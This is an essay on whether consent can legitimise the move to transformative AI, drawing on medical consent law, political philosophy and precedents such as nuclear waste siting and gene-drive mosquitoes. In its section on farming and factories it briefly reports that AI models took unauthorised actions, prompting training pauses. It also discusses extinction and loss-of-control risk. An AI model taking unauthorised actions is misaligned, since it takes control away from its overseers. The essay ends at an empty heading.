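# Can consent legitimise the transition to transformative AI?

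## What does consent do, and when is it valid?

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. Lawyers and philosophers developed the idea mainly for surgery, medical research, sex, contracts and government. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because a few companies are trying to build systems that, by their own account, could transform or end the lives of people who never agreed to the attempt. Whether those people have consented, or ever could, depends on what consent does in ordinary cases, where few doubt that it works.

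A surgeon who cuts open a stranger in the street commits battery, the civil wrong of touching another person's body without permission. The same cut wrongs nobody if the person is a patient who agreed to the operation, because she has waived, for this surgeon and this operation, a right that she keeps against everybody else. The bioethicists Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many philosophers speak of the moral "magic" of consent, since a word or a signature turns a wrongful act into a right one.

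Treatment without consent can wrong a patient even when it succeeds. In June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to an Ontario hospital, unconscious and bleeding heavily after a head-on collision. A nurse found a signed card in her purse that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew of the card but gave her transfusions anyway. She made a very good recovery, sued him, and won $20,000 for battery. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and that his treatment might well have saved her life, but the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). It held that a competent adult may refuse treatment even at the risk of death, and that a doctor's honest belief that he is saving a patient's life does not replace her permission.

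### The conditions of valid consent

A yes waives a right only if the person who gives it is competent, adequately informed and free to refuse.

A patient lacks competence when she cannot make the decision, for example because she is unconscious or too confused to weigh it. A delirious patient who nods has not validly consented to an operation. The law still lets a doctor treat a patient who cannot decide if delay would risk death or serious injury, nobody with authority to speak for her is available, and a reasonable person in her place would agree. Under this rule, Shulman could have given Malette blood without liability if she had carried no card. Some lawyers call the basis for such treatment "implied consent", but the Ontario Court of Appeal thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without consent.

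The clearest case of uninformed consent involves deceit. A doctor who states a grim prognosis in obscure Latin, so that the patient stays hopeful and continues treatment, has not obtained valid consent to it. A harder case is the patient who is told everything but understands little. Millum and Bromwich describe Miguel, a man with advanced lung cancer, whose oncologist explains the risks of an early trial of an experimental vaccine and gives him time to ask questions. A week later, after the first injection, he is surprised to hear that there are any risks, since she is a doctor. Patients like him are common. In a passage from *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), quoted on a University at Buffalo page, Tom Dougherty argues that if consent required patients to understand what doctors disclose to them, malpractice would be widespread. If no reform could secure that understanding,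 he adds, insisting on it would deprive people of valuable treatment and research.

Millum and Bromwich respond that valid consent requires little understanding. The person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Some patients lack even this. If a doctor asks, "May I draw your blood?" and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his yes does not give her permission to use a needle. But he need not know what will happen to his cells at the molecular level, and nobody knows everything about an experimental vaccine. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh 2022), a paper on how software agents might respect people's consent, lists a far stricter criterion, that the consenter's beliefs should be true and complete. Read literally, that would rule out consent to almost anything, including a tooth extraction. Legal standards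 are more modest. Some require a doctor to disclose what the profession usually discloses, some what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and some what this particular patient would. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard.

Consent is not voluntary when it is given under threat. A robbery victim who agrees to hand over her wallet gives the robber no right to it. The pressure can also be less explicit, as when a patient joins her own doctor's study because she fears, with good reason, that he will neglect her if she declines. People disagree more about whether consent is voluntary when someone simply lacks good alternatives. Some conclude that a poor man's consent to a risky trial is involuntary if the trial is his only way to get a life-saving drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the case of a rich patient who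 must take a very unpleasant drug or die. She has no decent alternative either, yet a doctor who treats her with her agreement surely does nothing wrong. One proposed way to distinguish the robbery from the two drug cases is to ask whether the offer itself unfairly took options away.

Consent that meets all these conditions still covers only what the person agreed to, which is its scope. In the Minnesota case *Mohr v. Williams*, a surgeon who was to operate on a woman's right ear found it less diseased than he had expected and operated on her left ear instead. The operation was skilful and, by the surgeon's standards, successful. When the case returned to the state's Supreme Court, Judge Lewis (1906) restated the court's earlier ruling that operating on the left ear without express or implied consent was assault and battery. The evidence had not settled whether she had given such consent.

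People can also withdraw some kinds of consent. If a patient agreed to a procedure yesterday but says stop today, a surgeon who carries on wrongs her. But a woman who has signed a contract to sell her car cannot undo the sale by changing her mind, and a voter cannot take back a ballot. The encyclopedia entry suggests that medical consent may serve to give patients continuing control over their bodies as well as to authorise a procedure. If so, a right to withdraw protects people only while withdrawal is possible, and an irreversible change to a whole society may leave them no time to withdraw.

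Ignorance can invalidate a person's consent without invalidating their refusal. The trial judge in Malette's case held that the right to refuse treatment does not depend on understanding the risks of refusal. The appeal judges left that question open, but they rejected the argument of her doctor, Shulman, that he could disregard her card refusing blood transfusions because he had had no chance to warn her. Medical practice likewise forbids forcing safe and beneficial surgery on a patient who refuses it because he has misunderstood the facts, although some philosophers would allow it. This difference between consent and refusal matters for any technology that most people do not understand.

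### Good, justified and legitimate

Shulman wronged Malette even though she recovered. Claiming that an outcome is good is different from claiming that it is legitimate, meaning that those who brought it about had the right to do so. People often confuse both claims with a third, that imposing the outcome was justified, meaning that there was good enough reason to do it despite the objections.

Suppose a river is about to burst its banks. No official can reach the valley in time, and a passing army officer with no authority there orders everyone out at gunpoint. The outcome is good if the flood comes and everyone survives, and bad if the banks hold and families have abandoned their animals for nothing. Given what the officer knew, the order may have been equally justified in both cases. Neither outcome gives the officer the right to rule the valley. The danger gave the residents a strong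 reason to leave, but the officer's order did not in itself give them a duty to obey, and neither would another order the following week.

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, draws a similar line for states. On this account, a kind of state is justified if it can be shown to be morally acceptable and better than any feasible arrangement without a state. A particular state is legitimate only if it has the right to impose duties on its subjects and enforce them, and whether it has that right depends on its actual history with those subjects. Simmons takes an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state that protects everyone in its territory and redistributes nothing. If somebody imposed such a state on a people entirely by force, it would have no greater right to enforce justice than some group of its own subjects, however well it protected them.

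Simmons acknowledges that most contemporary political philosophers disagree, and think that whatever justifies a state also makes it legitimate. He replies that a good state gives people a reason to consent to it, but having a reason to consent is different from having consented. He also rejects the practice, which social scientists take from Max Weber, of measuring legitimacy by whether subjects believe in it, because a government could then earn the right to rule by indoctrinating people. He does not think consent is always enough, since people cannot bind themselves to an immoral arrangement. Consent also binds only the person who gives it, so a state that is legitimate toward a woman who consented may be illegitimate toward her neighbour who did not. Even if something other than actual consent, such as a fair vote, can also confer legitimacy, the distinction between justification and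 legitimacy still holds, since the officer at the river had neither consent nor a vote.

### Four kinds of consent

Writers on AI and on politics use the word "consent" for several different things. Explicit consent is given in words or by an agreed sign, such as a signature on a hospital form. Tacit consent, sometimes called implied consent, is inferred from conduct. A patient who sees the syringe and silently holds out her arm gives it, and some political theorists think anyone who stays in a country does too. Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they have given it. Collective consent is agreement attributed to a group through some procedure, such as a referendum, even if some members disagree.

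These are easy to confuse. Hospitals that treat unconscious patients, or that take organs from the dead unless they had objected, often appeal to "presumed consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this can mean that the patient has presumably agreed by her silence, which is usually false, or that she would presumably have agreed had she been able to decide, which may well be true. Only agreeing by silence would be something she did. Her actual wishes, once known, also override any claim about what she would have agreed to. The emergency rule lets a doctor assume that an unconscious patient would want help, as a reasonable person would, but Shulman could no longer assume this about Malette after the nurse found her card.

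### Transformative AI and two jobs for consent

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. The AI transition is the change from today's society to one reshaped by such systems, and people who expect it disagree widely about where it leads. It might bring shared abundance, with output so high that everyone lives far better, or mass job loss, if machines do most paid work more cheaply than people can. Power might concentrate in a company, a government or a small group that controls the best systems. Humans might lose control, so that AI systems act in ways nobody can stop or correct. The worst outcome at stake is human extinction. Several of these outcomes could occur together, for example, plausibly, in a rich society ruled by a handful of people.

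People need to consent only to what would otherwise wrong them, and something can greatly affect a person's life without wronging her. A patient may desperately want the next donated kidney, but a waiting list can legitimately give it to someone ahead of her without her agreement. Similarly, a worker who suffers a loss because her employer loses business to a more efficient rival has usually not had her rights violated. A reckless AI developer that kills someone both harms her and violates her rights. Mass unemployment that a few firms knowingly cause falls somewhere between these two cases, and it is debatable which one it is closer to.

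Where consent is needed, it might authorise whoever makes decisions about AI, such as a company, a legislature or an international body, or it might justify the risk to each person exposed. A patient gives something like the first kind of consent when she appoints her daughter to make medical decisions for her, and something like the second when she agrees to a transfusion herself.

Someone who authorises another person to make decisions need not foresee each one, and the decider need not ask permission each time, so long as they keep to the terms. In the version that Simmons takes from John Locke, the members of a society unanimously transfer certain rights to the community, which then entrusts them to a government. How much they hand over is a separate question. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between being justified in enforcing directives, having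 the power to create duties by issuing them, and having a right to rule. For example, inspectors might be justified in shutting down a dangerous data centre even if their order alone gave its owner no duty to obey.

Consent to a risk is narrower and more personal. It answers one person's complaint that someone else endangered her. Since at least the Nuremberg Code, medical research has relied on each subject's own voluntary consent, and subjects may leave a study at any point. Applied unchanged to the AI transition, that rule would give every person alive a veto.

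Authorising someone to govern and permitting them to impose a risk are separate, and consent can do either without the other. Even if every adult voted to let a world body decide about AI, that body could still wrong someone by exposing her to a grave danger for a trivial gain. And if everyone accepted the risk of an accident at one company's laboratory, that would not give the company the right to govern the society its systems produced.

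Philosophers have not settled whether consent must meet the same standard in politics as in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if one principle governs both, then either tacit consent cannot legitimise a government, because it would not suffice for most medical studies, or it is good enough for those studies as well. The alternative is that consent serves different purposes in the two domains. Common practice leans towards this alternative, since a change in traffic rules can alter accident rates on a large scale, yet nobody thinks each citizen must agree to it first. Transformative AI would affect everyone at once, as traffic rules do. But medicine demands the most robust consent where the risk is high, the effect on a life is large, the choice depends on contested values, and the practitioner has conflicting interests and little supervision. A private, for-profit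 project that could transform or end billions of lives has most of these features.

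## Has anyone consented to the AI transition so far?

No company building advanced AI has asked the general public whether they accept the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the companies unfavourably with a reckless taxi driver. In his example, a passenger is riding with his two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger sensibly says no.

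Häggström wrote this in August 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was about to release GPT-5. He compares the taxi ride with the decision to release that model, and with the leading companies' wider choice to build ever stronger systems at full speed. He acknowledges some differences. The passenger knows the odds of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds that a new AI system causes a catastrophe. Far more is at stake with AI, both in the good it might do and in the eight billion lives it might end. The taxi driver also asked the passenger first, whereas Altman did not ask the people he might put at risk. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

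The difference in stakes is less one-sided than he suggests. Much of the story's force comes from the trivial gain, since jumping to save five minutes would be foolish even if everyone in the car agreed to it. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Jumping might now be a reasonable gamble, but if the passengers are able to answer, the driver should still ask before risking their lives. The complaint about consent therefore applies even when the gamble is reasonable, which matters because AI companies say they are pursuing enormous benefits. It also applies when the gamble succeeds. A driver who jumps without asking and lands safely has still wronged his passengers, so the complaint applies to the release of GPT-5 even though it didn't end the world.

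Häggström asks for collective consent to the AI transition, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. At first glance, he says, it seems immoral for Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But letting every person veto a large project would halt technological progress, and individuals who cannot opt out are not giving informed consent in the medical sense. He wants collective consent even for a transition that goes well, because it would still severely disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society. When he wrote, he saw neither such elections nor well-informed voters.

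### The public charge

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, put the charge more bluntly in a podcast that Daily Maverick quotes: "basically six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". By his account, the top AI leaders believe there is an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that humanity gets wiped out, and he asked whether eight billion people even know this. The Singju Post (2025), introducing the transcript of an interview he gave that November, summarises his view that a few chief executives privately accept serious extinction risks while promoting only abundance to the public.

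In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Truthdig, September 2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres calls the race a form of tyranny. Torres recalls that Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI planned to let wide swaths of the world elect representatives to a governance board. Altman explained that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. According to Torres, OpenAI never set up such a board, and its directors are mostly current and former executives.

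Torres's essay lists data centres, machine-made videos and chatbots alongside human extinction, but these complaints need separating. A woman whose feed fills with fake videos has reason to be annoyed, but a company doesn't usually need her permission to sell a product she dislikes. She has a far stronger claim to be asked about a project that might kill her. Torres and Harris also object to so few people having the power to decide, an objection that would apply even if the technology were safe.

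Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). His post drew more than 150 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

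Two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of this. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

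Coxon accused the companies of gambling, which is a charge of recklessness, and a gamble can be reckless even if everyone at risk has agreed to it. His post matters for consent because it and his colleagues' replies indicate that people building the technology foresee the danger. The post is not evidence of a particular misdeed. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for the company.

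### The argument, premise by premise

In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa draw a political question from Coxon's resignation. If the companies themselves believe that their systems could have consequences for all of civilisation, why does the decision about how fast to go still rest largely with them? Combined with Häggström's point about permission, this gives the following argument:

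1. A few companies are knowingly trying to build AI that, by the estimates of some of their own leaders and researchers, has a serious chance of killing people everywhere or of taking control out of human hands.
2. Knowingly exposing a person to a serious danger of this kind wrongs her, unless she has validly consented or something else gives those responsible the right to do it.
3. Almost nobody outside the companies has validly consented, whether in words, by conduct or through a collective procedure.
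4. Nothing else gives the companies that right.
5. Therefore, the companies are wronging almost everyone.

Some critics deny that the danger is serious. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. Others think superintelligence is far away. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says that today's systems are nowhere near matching the general capabilities of humans. If these critics are right, people have much less to consent to. But a company whose senior staff put the chance of extinction above 10% can't easily use this defence. A driver who believes his jump has a one in ten chance of killing his passengers treats them with contempt by making it, even if the bridge turns out to be a harmless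 stage prop.

Much also depends on how serious the danger must be before someone needs permission to impose it. Häggström says he would not object if the taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of a fatal accident, since he runs a far greater risk whenever he crosses a street. He doesn't say exactly where the line is, but he says his own limit is far below the current risk from AI, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in a billion could accept his principle and still think developers have done nothing wrong.

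Defenders of the companies can also argue that something other than consent gives the companies the right to go ahead. They might say that the benefits are large enough, that a rival would build the technology anyway, or that elected governments have allowed it. Whether or not these defences work, anyone who uses them is no longer claiming that people have consented.

The companies' own researchers come closest to having consented. Many of them know as much about the danger as anyone does, they chose the work, and Coxon showed that they can leave. Investors may soon be better informed than most people too. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and will have to disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in their prospectuses. Investors can then decline to buy, but people with no money to invest face the same risk to their lives without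 being offered a choice. Even those who buy shares agree only to risk their money, and neither they nor the researchers can waive anyone else's rights.

### Is using AI a way of consenting to it?

Many people use chatbots, often with pleasure, and some take this as proof that the public consents to what AI companies are doing. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke made a similar argument about government. Few people have ever sworn to obey the state they live in, but Locke held that they consent tacitly by enjoying what lies within its territory. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College lecture page, he says this covers owning land, taking a lodging for a week, and even travelling freely on the highway. By the same reasoning, using ChatGPT might count as consent too.

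Locke's own terms don't support that conclusion, however. A traveller on the highway must obey the law of the land "during such enjoyment", and her obligation under this passage ends when she leaves. But a woman who cancels her chatbot subscription remains exposed to whatever the company builds next. Moreover, the traveller's obligation is a duty to obey laws. The closest equivalent for a chatbot user would be a duty to follow the terms of service, for example by not using the chatbot to commit fraud. Accepting that duty would not give the company permission to endanger her life.

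David Hume attacked the argument from tacit consent in 1748. He thought it absurd to say that a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board, when his only alternative is to jump into the ocean and die. Hume argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is no freer to leave his country. People who find an AI race already under way are in a similar position, except that even moving to another country would not put them out of reach of a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

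Hume also argues that staying put can express consent only where someone "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". Most people, he says, think they owe allegiance by birth, so it makes no sense to infer that they chose to. This is a problem for anyone who claims both that superintelligence is coming whatever people do and that the public has consented to it by using AI. Someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable doesn't think it depends on her choice, so her use of a chatbot can't express consent to it. The belief is common enough that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has urged the industry to rethink it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

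Silence can still sometimes be consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons, whose distinction between justified and legitimate states appeared earlier, gives the example of a company chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Simmons set out the conditions for silence to count as consent in a 1976 article, which he revised for his book *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). An online guide to the article, *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, lists five. They are easiest to test on particular people, so suppose that Rosa is an insurance clerk whose manager has told her to draft letters with a chatbot, and Idris is a fisherman who has never used one.

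It must be perfectly clear that consent is called for, and the person must know this. When Rosa opens her account, she sees a box for accepting the terms of service, so she knows she is agreeing to something. But she is not told that by logging in she also accepts a risk of extinction. Idris has had no notice of any kind.

There must be a definite and reasonable period for objections, and people must know how to object. The chairman asked for objections and waited. Rosa's manager might take complaints about the software for a month, but neither he nor the AI company has invited her to object to superintelligence. Idris could write to a newspaper or join a protest, but he could do that whether or not anyone sought his consent, and nobody has told him that his silence will count as consent.

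People must also know when the time for objecting runs out. No AI company has announced such a date, and probably none could. According to Common Dreams, Wang warns that humanity is approaching a point of no return, beyond which people could lose control to far more powerful machines. If he is right, Rosa and Idris might miss the last moment when objecting could help, because nobody can say when it will be.

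The means of objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board on which a member can object only by cutting off his arm. Rosa has an easier option, since she can stop using the chatbot, but the AI company would see only an idle account and could not tell whether she was protesting against superintelligence or irritated with the software. Idris has abstained completely from the start but faces the same danger as Rosa.

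Finally, objecting must not be extremely harmful to the objector. Rosa might lose her job if she refuses to use the chatbot, and whether that is harmful enough to undermine her consent depends partly on how badly she needs the work. Idris can avoid chatbots with little harm to himself. This is the only one of the five conditions that his case plausibly meets, and it doesn't show that he has consented, because he has done nothing that anyone could take as agreement.

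Rosa may have consented to using the chatbot, since she comes close to meeting Simmons's conditions for that. She saw the terms of service, knew that clicking meant accepting them, and could have closed the window, though perhaps not without trouble at work. But agreeing to use a chatbot isn't consenting to the building of superintelligence, just as the patient in *Mohr v. Williams* had not consented to surgery on her left ear by agreeing to surgery on her right. A tool for drafting letters is very different from a superintelligence, even if one company makes both and uses its income from the first to pay for the second. Many people are glad that AI can predict the shapes of proteins or translate a menu but don't want a machine that could run the world.

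### More generous tests

Joseph Raz criticises Simmons's account. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, he says that a person consents by acting in the belief that her action will change what another person is permitted or required to do, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. She need not intend to take on a duty. In Raz's example, a notice at a park says that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor who has read it can consent to the rules by entering, even if she only wants to enjoy the park. On this test, Rosa could consent without meaning to bind herself, but she would still have to believe that her login changes what the AI company may do. She has no such belief about superintelligence, because she has seen no notice saying that logging in has that effect.

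Suppose an AI company's terms of service said, in large letters, that by continuing the user accepts the risk that the company's future systems will kill her. A user who reads this, understands it, has easy alternatives and clicks "agree" might well have consented to the risk to herself. This is about the best case for consent by use, but it still doesn't show that Idris has consented. A drug manufacturer can ask each person who takes a new drug to accept its risks, because those risks fall mainly on the people who take it. The risk from superintelligence falls on everyone, including people who have never heard of the company, and its customers can't accept that risk on their behalf.

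In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Michael Davis (2017) defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. This may be a sensible way for a state to treat its long-term residents. At most, it would let an AI company presume that a well-informed and enthusiastic subscriber is content for the company to continue, until she says otherwise. The company could not reasonably presume this about Rosa, who uses the chatbot because her manager told her to, or about Idris.

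Even an enthusiastic subscriber to an AI service may not have consented to the transition. Simmons distinguishes an attitude of approval from an act of consent, and only the act changes anyone's rights. He also thinks people often mistake other behaviour for consent. Someone might talk at length about how reasonable it would be to consent to the government, and look foolish if she then declined, but she still hasn't consented. Similarly, a man who pays for the best available model and tells his friends that superintelligence can't come soon enough may have no standing to complain when it arrives, and may even share some of the blame. But if nobody asked for his permission, he probably hasn't given it, even though he surely would have if asked.

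Publicity won't turn use into consent either. Since Coxon's post, many more people have come across the claim that developers fear their own technology. This may leave them better informed, but it doesn't give them a way to refuse. Similarly, a passenger who learns halfway across the canal that the driver had been worried about the jump hasn't agreed to it.

### Farming and factories

Another reply is that nobody has consented, but that this does not matter. Nobody consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution either, the argument goes, yet most people today are glad that both happened. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether one person consents to something specific, but hardly any sense to ask whether a whole society does, and it is better to judge such large changes by their harms and benefits.

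One answer is that some of what happened in the past was wrong. British mill owners put young children to work around dangerous machines, and the prosperity of later generations doesn't show that those children had no grounds for complaint. Georgette Malette's doctor likewise wronged her by giving her a blood transfusion, even though she benefited from it. Nor can people alive today consent on the children's behalf to what they suffered. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that our forebears could not possibly have been authorised to consent for us to the governments we live under, and it seems at least as clear that we have no authority to consent for them.

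It's also hard to see whom anyone could have asked for consent to farming, or what the question would have been. The first people to sow grain were trying to feed themselves. Farming spread over thousands of years through many small decisions, and nobody involved could have described the cities, kings and taxes that would follow. The AI transition is different because a handful of identifiable companies have announced what they are trying to build, and senior people in them have said that it might kill everyone. These companies can also choose to stop, at least for a while, and to start again. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions, and that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

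The industrial revolution is a harder case, because identifiable people did own its mines and mills, and many of them must have known that these killed people. But a mine endangered those who worked in it or lived nearby, and no mine owner thought his pit had a one in ten chance of killing everyone on Earth.

A closer precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Häggström recounts that some uncertainty remained about whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The project exploded its first bomb in July 1945 anyway. Häggström sees a parallel in the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in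 2023, in which the company concluded that the model was probably not yet able to replicate and gather resources by itself, and said that further research was needed. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who went ahead in 1945 did not know this, and they hadn't asked the rest of the world. The precedent shows that AI companies are not the first to take such a gamble on everyone's behalf, but it is hardly an argument that anyone had the right to take it.

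The comparison with industrialisation is more persuasive when people demand a say over economic change itself. Häggström wants democratic consent even to a transition in which nobody dies. But power looms ruined handweavers without, on most views, violating their rights. Similarly, a translator who loses her work to AI may deserve compensation without having had a veto. She has a much simpler objection to being killed by a runaway AI system, a risk that power looms didn't pose to handweavers.

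## How has consent been used to judge other technologies?

When power looms ruined weavers, the weavers had no accepted test of consent to appeal to. Medicine adopted such a test after the Second World War, and engineers, regulators and campaigners have since tried to extend it to other technologies. In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people, most of them doctors, of crimes that included deadly experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment set out ten rules for experiments on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

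Consent was only one of the Code's requirements. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, sorted the Code's articles by the moral principles behind them. Only two concern the subject's own choice, requiring that she consent and that she be free to leave. Most of the others restrict what experimenters may do even to willing subjects. For instance, experimenters must avoid needless suffering, and must not begin if they already have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the doctors running the experiment are also subjects. An AI developer who says he shares the danger with everyone else could not rely on that exception, because the Code would still require every other subject's consent.

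Van de Poel found nothing in the Code about justice, such as special protection for vulnerable groups. Later codes filled this gap. Fisher and Lightner (2009) recount in *Entering the Social Experiment* that the World Medical Association adopted its Helsinki Declaration in 1964, and that the US Congress passed a research act ten years later, largely because of the Tuskegee study. In that study, government researchers observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. The act created a commission whose 1979 Belmont Report became the basis for American rules on research with human subjects.

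### Engineering as an experiment on society

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers also experiment on people, because nobody can fully predict what a new technology will do once the public is living with it. In a later edition, quoted by Fisher and Lightner, they wrote that "the experiment is performed on persons, not on inanimate objects". They concluded that engineers owe the public the sort of advice a responsible doctor gives about a drug's side effects, and should respect people's right to decide whether to take part in the experiment.

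Their argument points to a real inconsistency. A post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) observes that Steve Jobs would have needed a decade of trials before selling a revolutionary cancer drug but could launch the iPhone without any, although its effects on society were also uncertain.

The comparison with medicine partly holds, because in both fields experts expose laypeople to risks that laypeople can't easily assess, and the experts can at least tell them what is known. But a patient decides about a risk to her own body. Some technologies also pose risks mainly to the person who chooses them, such as van de Poel's example of sunscreen containing nanoparticles, but an explosion at a chemical plant endangers a whole neighbourhood, including those who voted against the plant.

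Martin and Schinzinger proposed that when engineers cannot identify each person at risk, it is enough to spread the relevant information widely and get consent from a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel objects that if this group must be unanimous, one member could block a project of great benefit to everyone else, a point he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. He also points out that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet, because a new technology can have effects that nobody has thought of.

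Medicine and technology also differ in what people disagree about. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that patients rarely question the aim of medicine, because they want to get well, whereas people are more likely to dispute the purpose of a technology. She quotes a leaflet against 3G phone masts that called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". A more accurate estimate of the radiation would hardly have satisfied its writers, since they didn't think anyone needed the masts. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to surgery, so that people can discuss the goal as well as the risk, but that each individual should have less power to decide the outcome.

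### Nuclear waste

A government choosing a site for nuclear waste can at least ask the people who live nearby for their consent. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that the American plan for permanent burial lacked the consent it needed. Many Nevadans opposed a repository in their state, geologists could not reliably predict how the site would behave over thousands of years, and the people most likely to suffer from a leak had not been born. She proposed storing the waste for about a century where people could monitor and retrieve it, which would leave later generations a choice.

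She has also written about where hazards end up. *The Oxford Principles* (Rayner, Heyward and colleagues, 2013) cites her for the point that companies and governments have often tested or installed hazardous technologies in the most disadvantaged areas. A poor town may accept a dump because it has no other prospect of jobs, in which case its agreement is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

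In 1987, Congress told the Department of Energy to investigate only one site for a nuclear waste repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The governor of Nevada formally objected in 2002, as the law allowed, but the law also allowed Congress to override him, which it did that summer. Nevada kept fighting, and the Obama administration abandoned the project. In 2012, a federal commission recommended that the country look for communities willing to host a repository, an approach known as consent-based siting.

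Finland had already given municipalities a veto. In January 2000, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a nuclear waste repository, and the national parliament approved the decision the following year. Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station, so its residents knew the industry and depended on it for tax revenue. That probably made their consent somewhat better informed and somewhat less free.

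A community veto still requires somebody to decide which community holds it. In January 2013, two borough councils in Cumbria, in north-west England, voted to continue the search for a nuclear waste site in their area, but the county council voted against it and the search there ended. Nobody in Finland or England could ask for the consent of the people who will live above the waste in several thousand years.

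### Modified mosquitoes

The question of which community decides came up again in Florida in 2016. The British company Oxitec wanted to reduce a mosquito species that spreads dengue and Zika by releasing genetically modified males, whose offspring would die young, in a neighbourhood called Key Haven. In a non-binding referendum that November, about 65% of Key Haven's voters opposed the release, while about 58% of voters across the surrounding county supported it. The mosquito control board moved the trial elsewhere in the Florida Keys, where Oxitec began releases in 2021. The vote kept the trial out of Key Haven, but individual objectors at the new sites had no veto.

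Oxitec's mosquitoes were meant to die out, but a gene drive can spread through a wild population from a small release. It is a genetic change that most or all of an animal's offspring inherit, rather than the usual half. The research consortium Target Malaria hopes to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. It began more cautiously in 2019 by releasing sterile males without a gene drive in the village of Bana, in Burkina Faso. The researchers sought individual consent from people who took part in the studies, but for the release itself they relied on the village's agreement and the national regulator's approval. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government ordered the consortium to stop its work in the country.

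Bana could consent on its own behalf to the release of mosquitoes that would soon die. If the mosquitoes carried a working gene drive, Bana's agreement would cover only the first place affected. They would spread to neighbouring villages, and perhaps neighbouring countries, whether or not those places had agreed, and recalling the insects might be impossible.

### Online data

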